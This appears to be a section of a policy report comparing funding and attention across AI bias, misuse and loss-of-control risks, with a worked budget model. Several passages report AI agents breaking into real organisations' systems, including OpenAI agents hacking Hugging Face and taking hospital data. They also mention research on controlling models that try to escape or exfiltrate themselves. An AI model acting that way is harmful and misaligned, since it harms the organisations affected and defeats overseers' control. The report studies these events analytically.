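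The American body is also much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, when AISI was already spending tens of millions of pounds a year. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to give CAISI a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

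### The largest funders

One charitable funder now spends more on AI risk than either institute. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, distributes money that comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in the whole of 2025. (The organisation's giving to all causes in 2025 also came to just over $1 billion, which makes the two figures easy to confuse.)

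Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. At $1.30 to the pound, the grant is about four and a half times the Alignment Project's total funding.

Only rough estimates exist for other private funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compiles them from public information and describes many as best guesses. Its 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double the growth in Longview's published total between January and June. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also an estimate, because the foundation has so far announced only $130 million of grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes.

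Money for work on the social effects of AI comes from foundations, government and companies. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Bias is relevant to several of these but has no separate budget. An earlier programme, started in 2019 by the US National Science Foundation and Amazon, addressed bias directly, with $20 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

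General research budgets are larger still and are the least specific to risk. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI between 2026 and 2030, covering everything from mathematics to medical research.

| Main risk | Funder and programme | Amount | Period | What limits the comparison |
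|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and social effects | Humanity AI | $500m | Five years, announced in 2025 | No separate sum for bias |
| Bias | National Science Foundation and Amazon | $20m | Three years from 2019 | Older than the others, and only for research |
| Bias | Fairness Innovation Challenge | Up to £400,000 | Opened in 2023 | A single competition |
| Misuse | HM Treasury, biosecurity | £165m | Announced in October 2026, period not given | Also helps against natural outbreaks |
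| Misuse | HM Treasury, cyber defence | £130m | Announced in October 2026, period not given | Also helps against attackers who don't use AI |
| Misuse, in part | Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | More than $150m | 2026 so far | Covers biological risks unrelated to AI |
| Loss of control | Alignment Project | £27m | First round, 2025–26 | Includes company and charity money |
| Misuse and loss of control | AISI | £240m, plus £120m | 2026/27 to 2029/30; no period given for the £120m | Not split by risk |
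| Mostly loss of control and misuse | Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | More than $1bn | 2026, forecast | Commitments, some of which cover several years |
| Several | Longview Philanthropy | $350m | 2026, estimate | Partly recommendations to donors |
| Several | OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 2026, estimate | Includes the effects of AI on young people |
| None in particular | UKRI | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | Funds AI research in general |

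The rows for each risk can't be meaningfully added up, because some amounts are annual and others cover five years, some are promises and others guesses, and money that one funder grants to another may be counted twice. Even so, some gaps are too big for these differences to explain. Even if Humanity AI spent all its money on bias, that would be $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security in 2026.

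Companies' own spending is the largest unknown. Their contributions to public programmes are visible, but some are in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are offering Britain's biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which presumably cost them less than that to provide. Spending inside the companies can be large. OpenAI's search of its records after the Hugging Face breach, at more than $500,000 a day, would cost as much as the whole Alignment Project in about ten weeks.

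### Counting papers and people

Funding is an imperfect measure of research effort, because a professor who works on fairness may draw a university salary and never appear in a funder's accounts. Counts of papers and staff avoid this problem but have other flaws.

One way to measure research effort is to search conference papers for keywords. Stanford's 2025 AI Index did this for six leading conferences and found 1,278 papers on responsible AI in 2024, up from 992 in 2023. It sorts them into privacy, fairness, transparency, and a joint category for security and safety. Fairness is therefore counted separately, but the joint category can combine research on stopping criminals with research on keeping AI under control.

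*Mind the Gap!*, the study that describes the distraction argument, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. This measures how separate the two communities are, but it can't show what share of research goes to each of the three risks, because AI safety includes work on both misuse and loss of control, and because two equally closed groups could differ greatly in size.

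A third method is to list organisations and estimate the staff at each. Stephen McAleese did this in 2025 and estimated about 1,100 full-time people in AI safety, 600 of them technical, compared with about 400 in 2022. The count leaves out most fairness researchers, who work in universities rather than AI safety organisations. It is probably now too low, given how fast funding has grown. AISI says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, many of whom work on misuse.

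AI safety research has probably grown quickly from a small base, but none of these counts gives separate percentages for fairness, misuse and alignment. Anyone who quotes such percentages should be able to say how they classified a paper on making models refuse dangerous requests. It could count as alignment, because it is about getting a model to follow its developer's intentions, or as misuse, because the danger comes from the person making the request.

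### Why the money went there

Two decisions come close to assuming that AI risks arrive in order. In his letter, Kyle treats misuse as today's problem and risks from the models themselves as tomorrow's. Under Lutnick's word "demonstrable", a risk that nobody can yet demonstrate would have to wait. If his department required real incidents, CAISI would have had little reason to work on loss of control before 2026, when models broke into real organisations. If laboratory evidence was enough, CAISI could have started straight away. Lutnick's examples were all security threats, but this could reflect his politics more than a theory of when risks arrive, as his complaint about regulation suggests.

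Coefficient Giving provides the best evidence that an expected date drove spending, but the effect was the opposite of what the staged framing suggests. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, possibly within a few years, and lists this first among the reasons for spending more and faster. One of its teams plans specifically for such an early arrival, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. It also makes what amounts to a lead-time argument, that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they get today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

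Shorter timelines can't explain all of the growth, because Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals, partly to prepare for new donors. But its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that spending on AI safety and security more than doubled in 2025, while total giving rose by more than 50%. Shorter timelines are a plausible reason for the faster growth in AI spending, along with a larger supply of good projects.

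Other funders give reasons that do not involve timing:

- **Severity.** AISI chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. On these criteria bias could lose out even if it was doing more harm each year than any other risk.
- **Neglect.** In a job advertisement from early 2026, the AI Security Institute justified a new team on AI agents by pointing out that models of loss of control were "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. This is an argument for working on a risk because others have not.
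- **Political demand.** Kyle wrote that the new name brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it. (How much public attention to one risk takes away from another is a separate question.)
- **Donor interest.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund, with an expected $30 million in 2026, follows the priorities of its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, who wants off-switches and speed limits for AI.

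Donor interest may matter more than it first appears, because so few people are involved. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money from the funders it lists in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. If Tuna and Moskovitz had cared most about biased lending, the figures for loss of control would look very different. Their interests would be enough to explain the difference, without a theory about the order of AI risks.

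A funder's published reasons may not be its real ones, and a minister who renames an institute has an incentive to describe the change as good for security. But these decisions do show that a lopsided budget is weak evidence that the funder believes AI risks arrive in order. A funder could leave out work on bias because it thinks the risk has passed, because a regulator is already dealing with it, or because its donors prefer something else.

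### When one grant covers two risks

Research on one AI risk can also help with another, as cyberattack testing shows. Companies run these tests mainly to learn how much a model could help an attacker, which is a question about misuse. But when Anthropic searched its old test transcripts, it found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, so the transcripts also became evidence about loss of control. The company later reused the scenarios to compare models. Nobody had planned to use the tests to study loss of control, and some of the burden fell on the organisations whose systems Claude entered.

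AISI intends its teams to share this work. Its cyber team plans to build simulated company networks to test AI attackers in. The autonomous systems team expects to use similar networks, with the cyber team's help, to test whether a model could break into its developer's computers and steal a copy of itself. If each team had a separate budget and had to justify the whole cost by its own risk alone, both might decide against building the networks.

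Research on possible future risks can also build expertise that helps with real security breaches. Redwood Research has spent years on methods for controlling a model even if it is trying to escape, a risk that many people considered speculative. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

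AISI's test for criminal misuse probably carries over much less. AISI wrote many questions asking for help with crime, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing, and put them to various models. Another model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A model that refuses every question does well. But the OpenAI agent that took the hospital bed data had not been given a criminal request, so even a perfect score would have given no warning of what it did.

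## Whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to others

Critics of work on catastrophic AI risk have long argued that bias gets so little money partly because warnings about the end of humanity draw concern and political effort away from harm that is already happening. If they are right, AI risks compete for attention even when they overlap in time, and anyone who cares about biased hiring has a reason to want less talk of runaway AI.

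### The claim and its mirror image

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most developed version of this distraction claim. It responds to a May 2023 statement, signed by many leaders of the field, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public debate tends to settle on a few topics. Even if everyone had unlimited attention, rules designed for superintelligence may suit other problems badly. Limits on the open release of models, for example, could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

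Richards and colleagues think research on extinction should continue but need not be the top priority until the world passes certain "checkpoints", such as the full automation of mines, power plants and chip factories. Their reason is that AI systems will depend on people until then. So their argument works only if the checkpoints come early enough to leave time to build defences.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accuse AI companies of justifying warnings about the end of humanity with poor research that misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but complains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the schools of thought most associated with those risks get "outsized resources".

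These claims depend on several causal steps, any of which could fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, that wouldn't show that anyone stopped working on present harms.

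Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, advises people who fear superintelligence not to campaign on job losses, deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism instead. He accepts that these are real problems and that the issues overlap a little, but he thinks solving them would not stop companies from building superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead the public from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones. He has watched acquaintances in policy circles spend years drawing attention to bioterrorism without achieving anything he thinks would prevent a catastrophe.

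The two complaints are not quite symmetrical, since Soares is telling his own side what to say and is not asking anyone else to be quiet. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing the limelight. He found that calls for the other side to back off came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. (By his own account, his heart is mostly on the safety side.)

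Häggström also explains why the effect could go either way. Suppose legislators spend 100 hours a year on AI, 60 of them on bias and 40 on loss of control. If the total is fixed and loss of control takes 20 more hours, bias drops to 40. But if alarming news about loss of control persuades them to spend 130 hours on AI, loss of control can have its 60 and bias still rises to 70. In general:

change in attention to bias = change in total attention to AI risks − change in attention to the other risks

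Everything depends on whether the total grows, which is an empirical question.

### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence about individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

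Each participant in the three treatment groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers called "capability". The researchers later thought this question mixed up probability and severity, so in Study 2 participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, participants answered all three questions.

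The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings on the five-point capability scale by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should also lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for running many tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

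| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

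Six of the seven effects go against the distraction claim, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception, a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The drop is about 5% of the scale's range, similar to the rise in Study 1, so it would be unfair to count one and ignore the other.

Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Judging from its figures, the margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with its results. But Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate every statement, whereas Study 2 asked each person to rate one of each kind. The drop could be related to either difference. It could also be a fluke, which would not be surprising in a project with 69 preregistered hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no "consistent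 evidence" of distraction, which is a little weaker than their title and seems about right.

Concern about immediate harms also stayed high. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely to happen. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is slightly odd when one is a catastrophe and the other is bias or job losses, so the scale may be a poor guide to how bad they think each would be. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but on these measures the gap is in how likely they think the harms are.

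An earlier and much more modest experiment had a similar result. Friedrich surveyed students for *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, a project for a 2023 AI governance course, and found that prompting them to think about AI safety raised their support for solving AI ethics problems. Students who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other.

### Ratings are free

The experiments test whether concern about one risk weakens a person's concern about another. But the most plausible part of the argument by Richards and colleagues is about institutions that have to choose between risks, such as a committee with one free afternoon for a hearing, a newspaper with one front page or a funder with a fixed budget. People answering a survey don't have to choose, because they can rate every risk highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review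 of the risks of treating AI as human, interprets the result similarly. It counts the finding against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

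The exposure was also brief. Reading five headlines is very different from following three years of news coverage, which might gradually lead a reader to equate "AI risk" with extinction. The existential headlines in 2024 described things that might happen. A reader in late 2026 has also seen reports of AI agents breaking into real companies, which could affect people differently.

The experiments provide little evidence about Soares's worry, because they tested only whether existential headlines distract from immediate harms. The reverse effect needs its own test, though it is natural to guess that it is also small.

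### Indicators from 2023

The evidence on institutions is only observational, and most of it is old. Häggström summarises Grunewald's analysis of what happened to AI ethics after extinction risk from AI became a big news story in spring 2023. Häggström reads this as showing that AI ethics gained substantially in attention and resources over the rest of that year, though too much else was happening to be sure why.

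Grunewald used five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. The British AI summit the following month was a partial counterexample, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- **Searches.** Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 ethics-related topics and people. Two effects were clearly negative (copyright and "AI ethics" itself), two were clearly positive, and ten were indistinguishable from zero.
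- **Followers.** Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, had been $570,000 over five.
- **Environmentalism.** The comparison here was whether climate change had distracted people from older problems such as air pollution. Grunewald found this inconclusive.

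The obvious weakness of this evidence is that ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI generally. Ethics could have gained followers and grants, but fewer than it would have without the attention to existential risk. Grunewald's statistical model tried to allow for general interest in AI, but it assumed that nothing else drove interest in both existential risk and ethics, which is hard to believe when the same news story often mentioned both. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August may reflect decisions from before the spring. The evidence, which ends in 2023, makes an immediate collapse in support for AI ethics implausible, but it can't rule out a gradual loss of support.

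Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction mattered less than the one about how big the risks are. That seems right.­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

Somebody who considers extinction a fantasy will resent any money spent on preventing it, even if none was taken from work on other AI risks. The podcast debates analysed in *Why They Disagree* suggest something similar, since guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, and much less in their values. Proof that attention to one risk had not reduced attention to others would not change those forecasts.

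### Which messages make people act

Concern about an AI risk does not always lead to action, and risks differ a lot in this respect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied what would move people to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

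Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18 to 24-year-olds put it fourth. Inequality, the theme closest to bias, also scored poorly, as did mental health, where one unpopular message lowered the score. So the public's preference for concrete worries doesn't necessarily help people who work on discrimination.

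This method forces a choice, which the Zurich ratings did not, so one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. It doesn't measure distraction, such as whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and take existential risk seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks, which is close to the strategy Soares rejects. Their test supports their view of what gets people's attention. Soares's objection is about what happens next, since a voter who wants children protected from chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. Neither side has shown that its approach produces laws to prevent loss of control of AI.

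### Attention, political time and money

Public attention to AI risks probably has room to grow. In a five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Because AI gets so little attention, a frightening story about one AI risk can draw readers from subjects unrelated to AI and leave some of them curious about the rest of AI. AI risks are more likely to compete with each other where space or time is limited, such as in a single interview or a newspaper's weekly AI column.

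Political time is scarcer, but one law can cover several risks, as Biden's order did. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's policy work since that order, though they have been reluctant to cooperate. The coalitions are most likely to help each other when they want the same tool, such as incident reporting or outside audits. They compete when an institution has to narrow its scope, as Britain's did when it dropped bias, or when a remedy for one risk interferes with a remedy for another, as with open release.

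Spending on one AI risk most directly reduces spending on others when both come from a fixed budget. If AISI's total stays the same, more money for bias testing means less for something else. The trade-off is much weaker between funders. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so if its donors lost interest in loss of control, the money would more likely go to those causes than to audits of hiring software.

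## A worked budget for three risks with uncertain dates

When AI risks compete for a fixed budget, their order of arrival seems to determine which should get money first. About a decade ago, the Oxford researchers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a version of this problem for risks that could end human civilisation. Ord argued that most direct work on a distant risk should wait, and Cotton-Barratt replied that the risk might come early. Their arguments also apply to smaller risks, and simple arithmetic shows how much the order of arrival matters to a budget.

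### Ord on early and late work

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) begins with what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that another danger was more urgent, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

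Other things are not equal, and Ord gives four reasons to start some work early:

- **Course setting.** If people are working on the wrong thing, finding out sooner saves more effort.
- **Self-improvement.** Training, good management and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later.
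- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

He concluded that people should concentrate on the first three for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. Specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done nearer the time. He allowed exceptions, such as early research into whether a risk is credible.

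Serial depth is the reason that bears most directly on lead time (how far ahead of a risk's onset the work must begin), and the one Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. That looks too short for some defences, since Europe's first standard for high-risk AI took 41 months.

Ord's advice also depended on the threat being far away. In 2014, surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, then 25 to 35 years away. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave a median of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He now urges governments to hedge against an early arrival. But he thinks specialists may be neglecting slow projects, because a project that takes five years to produce results loses only about a fifth of its expected value if there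 is a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive before then.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted much of this but added a reason for doing direct work soon. If a risk comes early, only the people working now can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total work than if it comes late, after many others have had time to work on it.

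This matters because extra resources bring diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. Going from 1 unit to 2 then helps as much as going from 10 to 20, and the value of one extra unit is inversely proportional to the total.

He applied this to AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, and "later", 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, the value of work aimed at the soon case, relative to work aimed at the later case, is the product of three ratios:

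value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total resources if later ÷ total resources if soon)

The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on the soon case was therefore worth about three times as much as one on the later case, even though the soon case was much less likely.

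The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. Future resources then no longer affect the comparison, which depends instead on how much work each case has already received. People had done about three times as much work on the later case, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and slightly favours later work. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

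The inputs were so rough that multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and the highest 153. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the logarithm was doing "quite a bit of work". His more durable result is that it can make sense to spend more of the next pound on a less likely date than on a more likely one. His "soon" window closes in 2035, only three years before Ord's current median. If the two cases were equally likely and nothing else changed, both models would favour work on the soon case, by factors of 15 and 3.

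### Three risks and 90 units

The following example uses invented numbers, and none of them is an estimate of what bias, misuse or loss of control costs. Risks A, B and C will cost 10, 30 and 60 if nobody prepares. A funder has 30 units of money in each of three periods and can't move money between periods. Every 30 units spent on a risk before its deadline halves the loss from it, and money spent after the deadline does nothing:

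loss = unprepared cost × ½^(units spent in time ÷ 30)

So 10 units leave 79.4% of the loss, 20 units leave 63.0% and 30 units leave 50%.

In the first case, the deadlines fall in order, at the ends of periods 1, 2 and 3. A funder who believes the risks arrive in stages spends the first period's money on A, the second's on B and the third's on C. A funder who ignores the order puts 10 units into each risk in every period, so the money spent on A after period 1 and on B after period 2 comes too late.

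| Risk | Unprepared cost | One risk per period: units in time | Loss | Even split: units in time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 5.0 | 10 | 7.9 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 15.0 | 20 | 18.9 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 30.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **50.0** | **60** | **56.8** |

Following the order saves 6.8 because the even split wastes a third of the budget on deadlines that have already passed. Avoiding that waste is the sensible idea at the core of the staged framing.

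### When the dates are uncertain

Now suppose all three deadlines fall at the end of period 1, so only the first 30 units count. The staged funder has spent all 30 on A and loses 5 + 30 + 60 = 95. The even split has put 10 units into each risk and loses 79.4% of 100, or 79.4.

A funder who doesn't know which world this is can compare expected losses. The even split costs 6.8 more if the risks come in order and saves 15.6 if they come together. If p is the chance that they come together, the two plans are equally good when

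6.8 × (1 − p) = 15.6 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.30. Above a chance of about 30%, the even split is better, even though the risks are still more likely than not to come in order. A funder could accept the staged forecast as the best single guess and still be wrong to budget by it.

Whether 30% is a lot depends on the risks. In Amodei's 2026 essay, five risks arise from a single level of capability, which is close to the world where everything comes at once. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among the 14 mistakes Ord sees most often. Real dates would probably fall between the two worlds.

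### Adding lead time

In the ordered world, work on C might have to finish one period early, for example because engineers need the third period to install what researchers have designed. The staged funder, who doesn't start on C until period 3, would then be too late and would lose 5 + 15 + 60 = 80. The even split would have put 20 units into C by the end of period 2, so the loss from C would be 37.8 and the total loss would be 7.9 + 18.9 + 37.8 = 64.6.

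The even split is now better by 15.4, even though the risks arrive in exactly the order the staged funder expected. In the arithmetic, a defence that takes one period longer has the same effect as a risk that arrives one period sooner. So even if the dates are known, a 31% chance that work on C needs the extra period is enough to make the even split slightly better.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same halving rule in an economic model, which gives safety research a minimum lead time. The model considers an AI developer that has promised both to keep the monthly danger of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay its models by no more than a year. The numbers come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and are not measurements. Safety research has to halve the danger from the final model almost six times. Each halving takes about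 three months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, so the research needs at least 17 months. Pausing or doing things in a different order can't shorten that minimum.

The developer has 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises. A funder who waits to see how productive the research is could use up the time needed to do it.

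### Deadlines without priorities

Neither of the two plans so far is the best one. In the ordered world without the extra lead time, the funder should ask what each block of 30 units would save:

- The first 30 units on C save 30 (from 60 to 30).
- The next 30 on C save 15 (from 30 to 15).
- The first 30 on B save 15 (from 30 to 15).
- The first 30 on A save 5 (from 10 to 5).

With 90 units, the best choice is to spend 60 on C, 30 on B and nothing on A, even though A comes first. The total loss is then 10 + 15 + 15 = 40. The funder can do this by paying for C in period 1, B in period 2 and C again in period 3. The loss from A would have to be more than 15 before any of this budget should go to it.

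The funder can therefore use the order of arrival to work out the last date on which money for each risk is useful. The staged plan is wrong to treat the first deadline as the first priority, because priority should depend on how much each unit of money saves.

The result changes if A doesn't go away. Suppose A costs 10 in every period, as it would under staggered onset, and that money spent on it keeps working. Left alone it now costs 30 in total, the same as B. The best split is 20 units on A, all in period 1, then 20 on B and 50 on C. Each risk ends up costing 18.9:

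- A: 30 × 0.630 = 18.9
- B: 30 × 0.630 = 18.9
- C: 60 × 0.315 = 18.9

The total loss is 56.7, compared with 60 for one risk per period. The losses are equal because, under the halving rule, the next unit always reduces loss most when spent on the risk with the largest remaining loss.

In this example, work on bias, the early risk, deserves money only if bias continues. People use the staged framing to argue for dealing with the early risk first, but treating bias as a stage that ends soon weakens the case for funding that work. The evidence suggests that bias will continue.

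| Case | A, then B, then C | Even split | C, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines in order | 50 | 56.8 | 40 |
| All deadlines at the end of period 1 | 95 | 79.4 | 70 |
| In order, but work on C must finish one period early | 80 | 64.6 | 55 |
| In order, and A costs 10 in every period | 60 | 68.1 | 60 |

The plan in the last column is the best possible in both of the first two rows, so a funder unsure which of those two worlds is real doesn't need to know the probability. The 30% break-even point matters only to a funder who has ruled out that plan, for example because the law or public opinion requires some work on every risk. In the third row, a funder who also split the period 2 budget equally between B and C could reduce the loss to 52.4.

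### Disputed stakes

Everything above depends on the assumption that C would do six times as much damage as A, and people disagree about the stakes of AI by more than that. Gan uses a 75% probability of catastrophe for AI development at full speed, and notes that one group of forecasters puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures don't all describe the same event, but they show roughly how widely estimates vary.

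Suppose C's cost of 60 stands for a 75% chance of losing 80. Someone who put the chance at 25% would give C a cost of 20, and someone who put it at 5% would give it a cost of 4. The chance of all the risks coming at once above which the even split beats the staged plan would then rise from 30% to 48% and 63%, respectively. With C at 20 and the deadlines in order, the best split for A, B and C changes from 0, 30 and 60 to about 4, 52 and 34, so most of the money taken from C goes to B. If C cost 600 instead, a 5% chance of all the risks coming at once would be enough to favour the even split.

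Some economists would go much higher than 600. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate human extinction would be worth 87.5% of the world's total consumption every year. That figure makes every other risk in a shared budget look trivial, but it is probably a better argument for enlarging the budget than for taking money from people who work on bias.

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about the stakes on ethical grounds. Bostrom (2026) weighs the timing of superintelligence by its effects on people alive now, who will otherwise die of the usual causes. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. On that view, delay itself does great harm, which the three-risk example leaves out.

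Success may also be worth more in one world than in another. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this objection to concentrating on early scenarios. It estimates that, if nobody loses control of AI, the future is worth 30 to 50% more when AI automates its own research by 2035 than when it does so by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. If losses in the ordered world mattered 30 to 50% more, the break-even point would rise from 30% to between 36 and 40%. Forethought admits that the people who made this estimate might make a different one on another day. It still thinks researchers who can start immediately should mostly aim at the early scenarios, while funders should aim nearer 2035, since large sums take time to spend well.

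The cost of halving a loss is also a guess. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If halving a loss took 60 units instead of 30, the break-even point would be 36%, and the best split in the ordered world would be 0, 15 and 75. The break-even point would hardly move, but even more of the money would go to C. Returns could also follow a different pattern. If a defence is useless until it is finished, as a secure data centre is, it would be better to complete one defence at a time than to split the money evenly.

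### Shared defences and risks that interact

The example treats each defence as separate, but better checks on what an AI agent has permission to do seem to help against both misuse and loss of control. Suppose one defence protects fully against both B and C. The funder has put 60 units into it by B's deadline and 90 by C's, so B and C each add 7.5 to the loss. With A left undefended, the total loss is 25 instead of 40. If all the deadlines fell at the end of period 1, the loss would be 55 instead of 70.

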